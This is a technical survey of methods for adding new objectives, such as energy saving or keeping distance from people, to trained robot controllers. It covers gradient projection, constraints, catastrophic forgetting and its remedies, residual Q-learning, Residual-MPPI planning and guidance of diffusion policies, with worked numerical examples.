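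The study also shows why this remedy cannot replace a term for a new objective. The target body height was 0.60 metres. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based term. The second result is fine if the height target was only meant to help the robot learn to run, since that controller scored slightly better on the baseline reward, but it is a failure if the robot has to fit under something. The potential-based term tolerates a badly chosen weight because it has so little influence on the final behaviour.

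A typical reward already contains several terms that are only hints. Converting those terms can help an engineer who adds an objective, because it leaves fewer weights to interfere with the new one.

### Removing the conflict between energy and task

During training, the algorithm repeatedly calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's weights for the fastest improvement. A weighted sum of rewards adds the task and energy gradients, and the energy part can undo progress on the task. PEGrad, a method from Peri and colleagues, keeps the two separate, with one critic to predict task reward and another to predict energy use. It then removes the part of the energy gradient that would affect the task.

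Let $g_R$ be the direction that improves the task and $g_E$ the direction that reduces energy use. The method replaces $g_E$ with

$$g_E^{\perp} = g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R$$

which is the part of $g_E$ at right angles to $g_R$. For a network with only two weights, suppose that $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_E = (-2, 1)$. Their plain sum is $(-1, 1)$, which moves the first weight the wrong way and makes the task worse. The projection turns $g_E$ into $(0, 1)$, and the new sum, $(1, 1)$, keeps all the progress on the task. If the remaining energy part is longer than $g_R$, the method shortens it to the same length. No energy weight is left to choose.

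Peri and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with three random starting points each. Their controllers used 64 per cent less energy on average, measured as the sum of absolute torques, than controllers trained without the energy objective, with similar task performance. On four of six tasks with simulated four-legged robots, the result was better than any trade-off they had found by trying different weights.

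They also trained a controller for standing and walking in simulation, then ran it on a real Unitree Go2. While walking, the robot drew about 20 per cent less current than with a torque penalty with a hand-tuned weight. The current differed little when the robot stood still. A controller trained with no energy penalty made large jumps and failed to cover the test distance of 3.7 metres.

It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. A related method, which removes the conflicting part only when the two gradients oppose each other, did far worse on the humanoid tasks, where the robot made hardly any effort and fell over. But that method also didn't limit the length of the energy gradient, which Peri and colleagues suspect caused the failure.

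The projection protects the task only approximately, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. The method also rules out trade-offs that an operator might want, such as accepting a slower robot for twice the battery life, because it is designed to prevent any loss on the task.

A more serious limitation is that the projection protects only what the task reward measures. In early experiments with the Go2, one controller raised its body as high as it could, which lowered the torque but restricted the legs to short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. Both followed speed commands and reduced torque. To get a usable gait, Peri and colleagues added a reward for resembling recordings of the factory controller, which had its own weight. They suggest ranking all the objectives and applying the projection repeatedly, but leave this to future work.

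### Constraints and automatic weights

An engineer can also replace the weight with a limit. In 2022, Margolis and Agrawal described controlling the trade-off between task and shaping terms as an open problem. In 2024, Mahankali and colleagues, including Margolis and Agrawal, published a method that sets the limit on task performance. According to Peri and colleagues, the method trains two controllers side by side, one on the task alone and one on both the task and energy. Whenever the second does worse on the task than the first, it receives a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the size of this penalty to keep their task performance close.

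The advantage of this over a fixed weight is that the engineer does not need to know in advance what a good task score is, because the first controller supplies it. However, it requires training a second controller. A limit on energy avoids that, but the engineer has to know how much energy is reasonable. In either version the algorithm still adjusts a weight internally, so the robot may keep switching between gaits, as in the earlier example. A limit also does not fix a badly chosen measure, because a robot that wiggles in place can satisfy a limit on falls.

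PhySA uses a simpler rule to adjust its reward terms. It divides training into four phases of 2.5 million steps and, at the end of each, checks recent changes in stability, energy efficiency and reward. If stability has dropped by more than a set amount, or if nothing has improved, it edits one part of the reward, for example by raising the penalty on effort at the knees or removing a balance penalty. It made an edit at three of the eight checks in the two main runs.

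The argument for such a rule is that the right weight changes during training. A penalty that hardly matters while a robot is still falling over may dominate once it moves vigorously. However, somebody must also choose the thresholds and the list of permitted edits. The gain in smoothness did not carry over to a second simulator, even after Fu and colleagues multiplied the smoothness term by 50 or 60 to restore its original size. A search over 38 settings on the G1 found no significant improvement either.

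A different way to protect the task is to multiply the terms. Margolis and Agrawal calculated the total reward as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \, \exp(0.02\, r_{\text{aux}})$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of all the penalties and is never positive. If the penalties add up to −10, the robot keeps 82 per cent of its task reward, and at −50 it keeps 37 per cent. The total never becomes negative, so the robot cannot gain by ending an episode early, and a robot that earns no task reward gets nothing for saving energy. The factor 0.02 is still a weight, though. If it is too large, the robot can still gain by doing half the task with much smaller penalties.

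### Training one controller on many rewards

The adjustable controller in *Walk These Ways* can produce many styles of movement instead of just one. During training, the simulator kept changing the eight style inputs, and the reward depended on how well the robot's movement matched them. A human operator could then choose a style for each situation, such as a crouch to pass under a bar 22 centimetres above the ground. This flexibility made the controller worse at tracking speed on flat ground, especially when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time, and the controller still needed a person to choose the settings.

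Issa and colleagues later automated that choice. They trained a walking controller by the same method and froze it, then trained a second network to set its gait twice a second. Only this second network had an energy term in its reward. It also received a share of the walking controller's reward, so that it could not save energy by crouching. In simulation, the Go1 used on average 33.5 per cent less energy per distance than with the trot from *Walk These Ways*, and 27.7 per cent less than with a single controller trained on walking and energy together. Below 0.5 metres per second, however, the single controller was more efficient. On the real AlienGo, the new system completed ten trials without a fall.

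The inputs in these systems describe a gait. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) instead gives the controller the reward weights as an input. While the robot gathers experience, it always acts according to the original weights. The simulator stores the value of each reward term separately, so the algorithm can later recalculate the reward for any step under other weights. About half of the training updates use the original weights. In the basic version, the other half multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.

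Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.9 for speed in one step, and its squared torques sum to 1,200. With a torque weight of −0.0002, the total reward for the step is 0.66. With four times that weight, it is −0.06. The algorithm can train on both values, and because the controller receives the weights along with the observation, it can learn a different response to each weighting. When Nauman and colleagues withheld the weights from the controller, performance dropped sharply.

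After training, an operator can change the input and watch the result without another training run, though this is not the method's main purpose. Nauman and colleagues mainly found that the extra rewards help with the original task. On 23 simulated control tasks, the score under the original weights rose by around 10 per cent. On a set of tasks with a simulated dog, they replaced the random factors with the rewards of related tasks, and training reached the same level in less than half as many steps.

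The method has several limits for someone who wants to add an objective later. It has to be in place before the base controller is trained, so it cannot help with an existing controller. It also needs an algorithm that reuses stored experience, which rules out proximal policy optimisation. Finally, the operator can adjust an energy term afterwards only if the original reward or one of the related rewards already includes it, because a weight of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

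The robot's experience also limits what the controller can learn. A robot that always acts to maximise its original reward may rarely make the slow or unusual movements that other weights would favour, so the controller has little data to learn them from. Nauman and colleagues found that letting the robot explore under many different weights made the controller easier to adjust but lowered its performance on the original task.

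## Reasons to leave the trained controller unchanged

The case for freezing the controller depends on how further training affects its existing skills, and on testing, access and cost. The failures described so far don't support freezing it, because a steering module that learns from a badly written reward will show the same unwanted behaviour as a retrained controller.

### How further training erases skills

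An invented controller with two weights shows how fine-tuning can erase a skill. It sets how many centimetres a walking robot lifts its feet:

$$\text{lift} = w_1 + w_2 x$$

where $x$ is 1 on stairs and 0 on flat ground. With both weights at 5, the robot lifts its feet 5 centimetres on flat ground and 10 on stairs. An engineer then adds an energy penalty and fine-tunes on flat ground, where 2 centimetres is enough. Training lowers $w_1$ to 2, which also cuts the lift on stairs to 7 centimetres, and the robot trips. The reward gave no warning, because no stairs came up in training. Weights of 2 and 8 would have handled both surfaces, but only data from stairs could have raised $w_2$.

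Further training can erode a controller's skill on stairs even if the simulator contains stairs, because the robot's own behaviour determines which situations it reaches. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes situations close to the start of an episode from far ones, which the robot reaches only by handling the close ones well. If the controller is slightly wrong in the close situations, early training concentrates on them, and skill in the far ones decays before the robot reaches them. The paper lists a slight change in the reward as one cause of such errors.

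In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The base controller could do only the last two. It lost both skills while learning the first two through fine-tuning. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero, although it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. It later relearned the skill, but with a different movement. Fine-tuning was no better overall than training from scratch.

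Forgetting also affects vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), such a model learned new tasks from demonstrations and reached 93 per cent success on them, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 per cent, and to zero on six of them.

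### Remedies for forgetting

Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak opponent, though, because engineers can protect old skills while they train. Wołczyk and colleagues tried four ways.

| Remedy | What it adds to fine-tuning | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | A penalty $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i^* - \theta_i)^2$ for moving the weights $\theta_i$ from their old values $\theta_i^*$, with a larger $F_i$ for weights that matter more to the old behaviour | The old weights and an estimate of each $F_i$ |
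| Replay of old behaviour | A penalty for acting differently from the base controller in situations from its original training | Stored observations |
| Kickstarting | The same penalty, but in the situations that the robot meets during fine-tuning | A copy of the base controller |
| Old experience in the buffer | Training on the original experience along with the new | Stored experience and an algorithm that reuses it |

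Replay of old behaviour worked best on the robot arm, with the controller completing all four stages in 80 per cent of episodes. The buffer came second and the weight penalty third. Kickstarting failed completely because it also held the controller to its old behaviour in the two stages the controller had never learned.

Later results with replay vary. In *RECALL* (2026), fine-tuning a vision-language-action model on new demonstrations alone destroyed earlier skills, while mixing in the old data preserved them. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control* replaced the old data with demonstrations the model had generated, and success on earlier tasks rose only from 21.4 to 36.0 per cent. *ACCRUE* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 0.529 for plain experience replay over a sequence of tasks, compared with 0.037 for its own method.

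Another remedy is to train fewer parameters. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 parameters instead of a million. The training method also matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) found, on language models and simulated robot tasks, that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised training on examples, and that forgetting increased with the shift in a model's output distribution.

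*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) as evidence that reinforcement learning through low-rank adapters can retain a vision-language-action model's skills well. It attributes this to small updates within a large pretrained network. Tharwat and colleagues tested a smaller controller on a simulated arm with a drawer, a sliding door and lights. The controller learned eight tasks in sequence through adapters and reinforcement learning, and its average success fell from 63.7 to 11.7 per cent. The quadrotor controller, which fits on a microcontroller, is probably smaller still.

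Evidence from language models does not settle whether adapters protect earlier skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues to show that adapters sometimes damage earlier skills as much as full fine-tuning does, but Tharwat and colleagues cite the same study as a sign that adapters reduce forgetting.

Freezing the controller does not entirely prevent losses on other tasks, because an added module that stays on affects all of them. *FlowDAgger* (2026) adapted a controller to a hammering task and then tested it on five other tasks, where the base controller had averaged 96 per cent success. With low-rank adapters, the average fell to 30 per cent. With a module that corrected the frozen controller's actions, it fell to 69 per cent, mostly because success on one task dropped to 8 per cent.

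Tharwat and colleagues measured the effects of freezing and rehearsal separately. Their base controller is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions, and their steering module chooses that noise. They adapted to one task at a time and recorded the average change in success across all eight tasks.

| | Without rehearsal of the other tasks | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | −43.9 points | −12.7 points |
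| Steering the frozen controller | −5.3 points | +1.6 points |

In this case, freezing helped somewhat more than rehearsal, and combining the two worked best. An engineer who fine-tunes with rehearsal can therefore avoid most of the damage, but needs some way to revisit the old situations.

Rehearsal also preserves the old controller's faults, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these remedies can stop a poor controller from improving. To meet an energy objective, the robot has to change its gait on flat ground, and a penalty for any departure from the old gait would discourage this. The engineer therefore has to decide where to keep the old behaviour.

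### Testing the controller again

According to Das and colleagues, an engineer who changes a controller's weights has to validate it again, and keeping a fine-tuned variant for every preference multiplies that work. They do not measure how much testing a frozen controller saves.

Leaving the controller unchanged may save little testing, because the robot runs the controller and the module together, and earlier tests covered only the controller. In the surveillance-camera task, the base controller completed 99.1 per cent of episodes without a collision. Adding a simpler version of the module, which could only add small offsets to the activations, cut this to 45.8 per cent, even though the base controller's weights were unchanged. With the full module, the figure was 96.5 per cent. Both versions kept their edits within fixed bounds, but small edits accumulate over an episode, and Das and colleagues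 state that the bounds guarantee neither safety nor stability.

Earlier tests remain more useful if the module rarely acts. In the 2025 collision study, Das and colleagues used a classifier to flag activations that tend to precede a crash. The quadrotor flies exactly as before until several flags in a row have filled a short history buffer. Old test results therefore still apply to flights in which the module never acts, and the engineer can concentrate new tests on flights in which it does. A retrained controller may act slightly differently everywhere, as may a controller with a formation module, which edits the activations at every step.

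The base controller also remains available as a tested fallback. But switching back to it mid-flight can put it in a situation it has rarely encountered, such as four quadrotors half a metre apart, so the engineer has to test the switch too.

### Missing rewards, simulators and data

An engineer who lacks the original reward can still fine-tune on the add-on reward alone, but this can ruin the controller's performance on the original task. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) penalised the angle of one joint in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as if the joint's motor had broken. The joint moved less, but the score on the original task fell from 5,896 to −1,150.

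A missing reward does not rule out further training, however, because the base controller's own choices can stand in for it. If the base controller $\pi$ is close to the best for its task, it gives high probability to actions with high long-term reward. Wang and colleagues therefore train a new controller $\pi_\theta$ on

$$r_{\text{add-on}} + \omega' \log \pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\alpha} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

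The middle term rewards actions that the base controller favours, and the last keeps the new controller from settling on a single action too soon. Suppose the base controller steps with probability 0.9 and hops with probability 0.1. The logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3. With $\omega' = 1$, hopping costs 2.2 more than stepping, so the robot should hop only if the add-on reward makes up the difference, now or later. (This ignores the last term.)

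With this method, HalfCheetah kept a task score of 5,845. Setting the two coefficients equal gives a common penalty for departing from the base controller, which kept 5,776. On Ant, a four-legged robot given an add-on reward for moving sideways, the original task score fell from 4,581 to 1,341 with the method and 369 with the penalty, while a controller trained with access to the original reward kept 3,543. The method assumes that the base controller is optimal and that its action choices follow a particular distribution, which may not be true of real controllers.

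Both routes are harder without a simulator. Das and colleagues trained their formation module in a simulator and needed access to the controller's activations, so a customer who could not see inside the network could not have used their method. Tharwat and colleagues replaced the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. For a real Franka arm, they trained one on six hours of human-operated movement, then trained the steering module entirely on its predictions. Noise steering also needs no access to the controller's weights, as long as the customer can choose the noise, which gives it an advantage over fine-tuning when a vendor keeps the weights secret.

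Forgetting is a stronger reason to leave the controller unchanged when no observations or experience were stored, because an engineer who fine-tunes it then cannot use the two remedies that worked best on Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm.

### Several objectives on one controller

An operator might want a robot to use little energy on long trips and keep well away from people during the day. With a frozen controller, each objective can have its own module, which the operator switches on when needed. Low-rank adapters are similarly convenient, since removing one restores the original weights.

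Training new skills in separate parts of the network can make it impossible for the controller to forget old ones. *Continual Humanoid Motion Learning* (2026) adds a new network column for each skill of a Unitree G1 humanoid and freezes the earlier columns. The new column can use the earlier ones but cannot change them. The drawback is that the network grows with every skill.

Modules may also interfere with each other if the operator switches on two at once. Suppose a quadrotor has half a metre of free space on its left. One module moves it 30 centimetres left to restore a formation, and another moves it 30 centimetres left to avoid a camera. Either movement is safe alone, but together they move the quadrotor 60 centimetres and cause a collision. Das and colleagues trained a separate module for each behaviour and tested each alone, even though all the modules edit the same layer.

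Using one module for every task avoids the growth but brings back forgetting. Tharwat and colleagues trained a single module in sequence on eight new tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Without rehearsal, success on a task later fell by an average of 78.3 points. The module also lowered the frozen controller's success by 30.8 points on tasks the controller had already mastered.

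The remedy stores only the opening images of old tasks, about 400 frames over the whole sequence. The world model starts from these images and predicts how each old task would unfold under the previous module. A new module then learns the current task, with a penalty whenever its noise in those predicted situations differs from the previous module's. For skills that no module has steered before, the penalty keeps the noise close to its ordinary random distribution.

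With this rehearsal, average success on the eight tasks rose from 10.4 to 74.9 per cent, and forgetting fell to 8.3 points. Storing full recordings worked almost as well but took about 59,000 frames. Rehearsal worked even though the world model was inaccurate. Controllers that learned from versions of the demonstrations generated by the model succeeded only 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.9 per cent for those that learned from the real ones.

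Eight separate modules did better still, at 91.3 per cent, but the system had to know which task it was doing. If an operator already selects the objective and storage is cheap, separate modules are the better choice. These experiments tested one task at a time, so they don't show what happens when two objectives apply together.

### Training time

Training a small module presumably takes fewer resources than training a whole controller, but few studies measure the difference. In the collision study, Das and colleagues say retraining takes a lot of resources but give no figure. In the formation study, they gave steering and fine-tuning the same number of simulated steps but did not report that number.

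Tharwat and colleagues report that training a module on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, took about an hour per task for the simulated arm with the drawer, eight hours per task on LIBERO and 30 minutes per task for the real arm. The hour for the simulated arm includes rehearsal, which lengthened each run by a quarter. On LIBERO, generating the rehearsal data took 30 minutes on five cards. These times exclude training the world model, the base controller and the networks that recognise success.

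The comparison methods had the same training budget for each task, so these times do not show that steering is faster. Within that budget, steering succeeded much more often than low-rank adapters but only slightly more often than fine-tuning all the weights. On single tasks with the simulated arm, steering without rehearsal reached 81.8 per cent success, compared with 79.2 for full fine-tuning and 67.1 for adapters. On LIBERO, steering reached 91.3 per cent and adapters 59.2.

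A module also uses computing time on the robot whenever it is switched on, whereas a fine-tuned controller runs as fast as the original if it is the same size.

### What the case assumes

Freezing the trained controller makes sense only if it is worth keeping, because an added module may compensate for its weaknesses but will not improve the controller itself.

The frozen controller must also be able to produce the movements that the new objective requires. A low success rate does not prove that it can't, since steering raised the frozen LIBERO controller's success rate from 10.4 to 91.3 per cent on tasks outside its training. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest why a controller may have unused skills. A robot that learns to wipe a table with a towel also learns to grasp towels, which it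 would need to do to hang one on a hook, but its usual commands may not be able to call up that skill separately. They addressed this by training the controller on more detailed commands. If the frozen network cannot produce the required movement at all, a module has to issue its own motor commands, or the engineer has to retrain the controller.

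## Steering by reweighting the controller's own actions

A steering module can start from the controller's own action distribution and shift some of the probability towards actions that suit the new objective. The base controller still determines which actions are plausible, and the module changes how often the robot takes each one.

### Tilting a single decision

Suppose a quadrotor is flying towards a person. Its controller continues straight ahead with probability 0.70, veers slightly with probability 0.25 and swings wide with probability 0.05. The operator wants more distance from people and gives the three actions add-on rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The module multiplies each probability by the exponential of its add-on reward, then divides by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

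$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{add-on}}(a)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\beta$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the module steers. With $\beta = 1$ the calculation is:

| Action | Old probability | Add-on reward | Multiplied by | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Veer slightly | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
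| Swing wide | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The wide swing becomes four times as likely but is still the least likely action, because the base controller rarely chose it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would become the most likely action, at a probability of 0.52, and with $\beta = 2$ it would rise only to 0.11.

This formula gives the distribution that maximises the average add-on reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution departs from the old one. In the example, the average add-on reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 at a divergence of 0.25, for a net score of 0.56. Always swinging wide would give an add-on reward of 2, but its divergence is 3.0, so its net score is −1.0.

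An action with probability zero stays at zero, however large its add-on reward, and a very rare action is nearly as hard to reach. With $\beta = 1$, an action that the controller takes once in a million times needs an add-on reward about 13.8 higher to become as likely as one that it takes almost always. Controllers with continuous actions usually draw them from a bell curve, which never reaches zero, but the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the distance from the centre. To become as likely as the central action, an action five standard deviations away needs an add-on reward 12.5 higher, and one ten standard deviations away needs 50 higher.

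### How a controller can stand in for its reward

The calculation above includes only the immediate add-on reward. A small swerve now might force the quadrotor to pass close to a second person a moment later, so the module also has to account for future rewards, which should include those from the original task. An engineer who lacks the original reward can use the base controller's log-probabilities in its place, as Wang and colleagues did in *Residual Policy Gradient*.

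The substitution is exact if the base controller learned in a particular way. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the algorithm maximises the reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action distribution, a measure of its randomness. Soft actor-critic works this way. The best controller under this objective takes good actions most often and slightly worse ones somewhat less often. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning* (2023), start from the exact relationship:

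$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward, including the entropy bonus, that the robot can expect from now on if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the corresponding value of the state before the robot has chosen an action. Taking logarithms gives $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. But $Q(s,a)$ is also the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, so

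$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward with $V$ as the potential, so they do not change which controller is best. An engineer can therefore train a new controller on the original task without knowing $r$, by rewarding it with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Including the add-on reward as well trains it to pursue both objectives.

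For example, suppose a robot at a fork can take a short route that earns 3 points of original reward or a long one that earns 2, and then has no further choices. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the best controller takes the short route with probability 0.73 and the long one with probability 0.27. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, even though the robot collects those rewards only after the fork. If the long route avoids a surveillance camera and earns an add-on reward of 1.5, adding this to its logarithm gives 0.19, which is 0.5 higher than the short route's −0.31. Someone who knew the original rewards would find the same margin by comparing 3.5 with 3.

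The engineer usually doesn't know $\alpha$. A controller may rarely take an action because it learned that the action earns much less reward than the alternatives, or because it was trained with a low $\alpha$, which magnifies small differences in reward. Li and colleagues therefore combine $\alpha$ and the importance of the original task into a single weight, $\omega'$. Their method doesn't need the original reward, but the engineer still has to tune $\omega'$.

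### Residual Q-Learning

A module still has to learn how each action affects the new objective later on. Residual Q-Learning trains a network, $Q_R(s,a)$, to predict the difference between the value of an action under both objectives and its weighted value under the original one. The new controller combines this prediction with the frozen controller's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) + \omega' \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\alpha}\right)$$

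where $\hat\alpha$ is the new controller's temperature. If $\omega'$ and $\hat\alpha$ are equal, this is the earlier tilting formula with $Q_R$ in place of the immediate add-on reward.

To train $Q_R$, the algorithm takes a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and moves its prediction towards

$$r_{\text{add-on}} + \gamma\,\hat\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s',a') + \omega' \log \pi(a' \mid s')}{\hat\alpha}\right)$$

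The term with the sum is a smoothed maximum over the next actions. It includes the base controller's log-probabilities, so the prediction assumes that the original task will keep influencing the robot's actions.

Leaving this out simplifies the calculation but gives poor results. An estimate based on the add-on reward alone overrates actions that make no progress on the original task. For example, a car that only has to avoid touching the lines of a parking space can succeed by never parking. When Li and colleagues tried such an estimate on a simulated parking task, the car parked less reliably than under the base controller and touched the lines more often than with the full method.

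The table shows some of their results from 4,000 episodes per controller. On the highway, the new objective was to stay in the rightmost lane, and the score is the average lane position from 0 (left) to 1 (right). In parking, the new objective was to avoid touching the lines, and the score is the share of episodes in which the car didn't touch one.

| Task and base controller | Task success, before → after | New objective, before → after |
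|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on the reward | 97.2% → 97.2% | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Parking, trained on the reward | 99.1% → 98.7% | 57.6% → 96.1% |
| Parking, trained by imitation | 70.9% → 83.6% | 11.3% → 66.1% |

The original reward, which also measured efficiency, fell by about 5 per cent in the first highway result, a drop that the success rate does not reflect.

Whether this counts as steering depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. On the highway, the car chooses from a short list of actions, so the module can compute the new probabilities directly from the frozen controller and $Q_R$. In parking, steering angle and acceleration are continuous, so the algorithm trains a second network to output them. Because that network drives the car in place of the base controller, this version amounts to retraining without the original reward.

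Li and colleagues also tried training soft actor-critic on the reward derived above, the add-on reward plus $\omega' \log \pi$. In theory the best controller is the same as with $Q_R$, but training failed on the parking task. They suspect that the log-probability makes the value estimates harder to learn. The same reward later worked on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with an algorithm based on proximal policy optimisation, so the failure seems to come from the learning rather than the objective.

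### Planning at run time: Residual-MPPI

A robot with a good predictive model can skip the training of $Q_R$ and work out the consequences of its actions as it goes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, do this for continuous actions. Their method needs the frozen controller's action distribution and a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every control step, the planner does the following:

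1. It applies the base controller's most likely actions in the dynamics model to get a draft plan several steps long.
2. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the plan and adds different random noise to each.
3. It simulates every copy and adds up $r_{\text{add-on}} + \omega' \log \pi$ over the steps, with a correction for the size of the noise.
4. It averages the noise, giving exponentially more weight to copies with higher scores, and adds the average to the draft.
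5. It sends the first action to the robot and starts again.

Suppose three copies change the steering by +0.1, 0 and −0.1 and score 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the planner changes the steering by about +0.06.

The log-probability gives the planner information about the distant future of the original task. If we sum the derivation's formula over a plan of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel and the value of the final state remains. A planner that looks only a second ahead can therefore still account for how good its final state is for the original task. It has no such information about the add-on reward, so it cannot account for anything that affects the new objective after the last planned step.

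In the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, Wang and colleagues steered GT Sophy, a controller that had beaten the best human players. GT Sophy tended to cut corners across the grass, and the add-on reward penalised leaving the track. Off-track steps per lap fell from 93 to 9, and then to 4 after the researchers updated the dynamics model with data from the steered car. With the updated model, lap time rose from 117.8 to 122.9 seconds. The car could not finish a lap when the researchers left out the log-probability, or when they replaced it with a version of the original reward that did not account for anything after the end of the plan.

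On four standard simulated robots, the log-probability mattered less. Leaving it out made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. For two of these, Wang and colleagues had set $\omega'$ to 0.0000002 or less, so the term could have had hardly any influence. The robot probably kept its old behaviour because the planner searched only close to the base controller's actions. On Ant, which again had to move sideways as well as forwards, leaving out the term lowered the original score from 5,985 to 5,093. Controllers retrained on both rewards, with far more data, scored higher than the planner on all four robots.

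The method needs no new controller, but it does need training data for the dynamics model, about 2,000 laps in the racing game. It must also finish its calculations before the next action is due. The game accepted ten commands per second, so the planner had a tenth of a second to test 500 copies of a 15-step plan covering the next 1.5 seconds. This took 7,500 simulated steps on a desktop graphics card. A quadrotor that acts 100 times per second would leave a hundredth of a second for each decision.

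### When the probabilities are misleading

The derivation holds only for a base controller that is optimal under entropy regularisation. If a real controller regularly makes a mistake, the mistake counts in the formula as something the original task rewards. Steering still improved the imitation-trained parking controller on both objectives, but the steered controller parked less reliably than the unsteered one trained on the reward. Li and colleagues think parking improved because the add-on penalty for touching the lines also kept the car in the right place.

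A controller can also be good at its task while its action probabilities are a poor guide to the alternatives. *Residual Policy Gradient* notes that many controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation use the same spread of actions in every state. If that spread is 0.1, steering 0.2 away from the centre lowers the log-probability by 2, whether the robot is crossing an empty field or walking along a ledge. A controller that fitted the theory would have a narrow spread on the ledge, so the same change would lower the log-probability much more there. The quadrotor controller was trained with this algorithm, so an engineer who wants to steer it this way should check how its spread varies between states.

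Steering also takes the robot into situations the base controller rarely met, where its probabilities may be unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest adding known parts of the original task, such as avoiding collisions, to the add-on reward, and using base controllers that have learned a wider variety of behaviour.

Base controllers with similar task scores can respond very differently to steering. In the Residual-MPPI tests on HalfCheetah, a controller trained on the reward scored 2,450 on the original task and one trained by imitation scored 2,289. Steering cut the add-on penalty by 83 per cent for the first and 14 per cent for the second. The planner searches near the base controller's actions, and the imitation-trained controller began with more than twice the penalty, so the plans it needed may have been too far from its own actions for the planner to find.

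### Guiding a diffusion policy

A diffusion policy generates a whole trajectory, such as the next few positions of a robot's body, by starting from noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. It does not directly output the trajectory's probability, so a module cannot simply multiply probabilities as in the first example.

It can still apply the tilt through gradients. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ and $c(\tau)$ is a cost for the new objective, the logarithm of the tilted distribution is $\log p(\tau) - c(\tau)/\beta$, apart from a constant. The direction that raises it fastest is

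$$\nabla \log p(\tau) - \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla c(\tau)$$

Each denoising step moves the trajectory roughly toward movements the policy has learned. The module adds a small movement down the slope of the cost. Suppose a planned position is 0.6 metres from a person and the cost is $(1 - \text{distance})^2$ for distances under a metre. The slope is −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the module moves the position 8 centimetres away from the person. The next denoising step then adjusts the trajectory back toward the learned movements.

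Early in the process, the trajectory is mostly noise, and the gradient of its cost is a poor indicator of the finished movement's cost. The right guidance strength can therefore vary with the noise level. Guidance that is too strong can produce a trajectory unlike anything in the training data. The cost also needs a usable gradient, which a rule such as "collision or no collision" doesn't have.

### SWAP: choosing among samples

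*SWAP* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026) steers a Unitree G1 humanoid without using the gradient. It draws 32 trajectories from a frozen diffusion policy, scores each against the new objective and executes the best. A separate frozen controller turns the chosen trajectory into joint movements and keeps the robot upright. To train the diffusion policy, the researchers recorded simulated movements and then placed virtual obstacles only where the robot's body had not been, so every recorded movement was free of collisions.

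The number of samples takes the role of the temperature. In the quadrotor example, the wide swing has probability 0.05, so it appears at least once in 19 per cent of batches of 4 samples and 81 per cent of batches of 32. A trajectory with probability 0.001 appears in only 3 per cent of batches of 32. Choosing among samples only produces behaviour that the base policy would have produced, but when the desired behaviour is rare, the batch often doesn't contain it.

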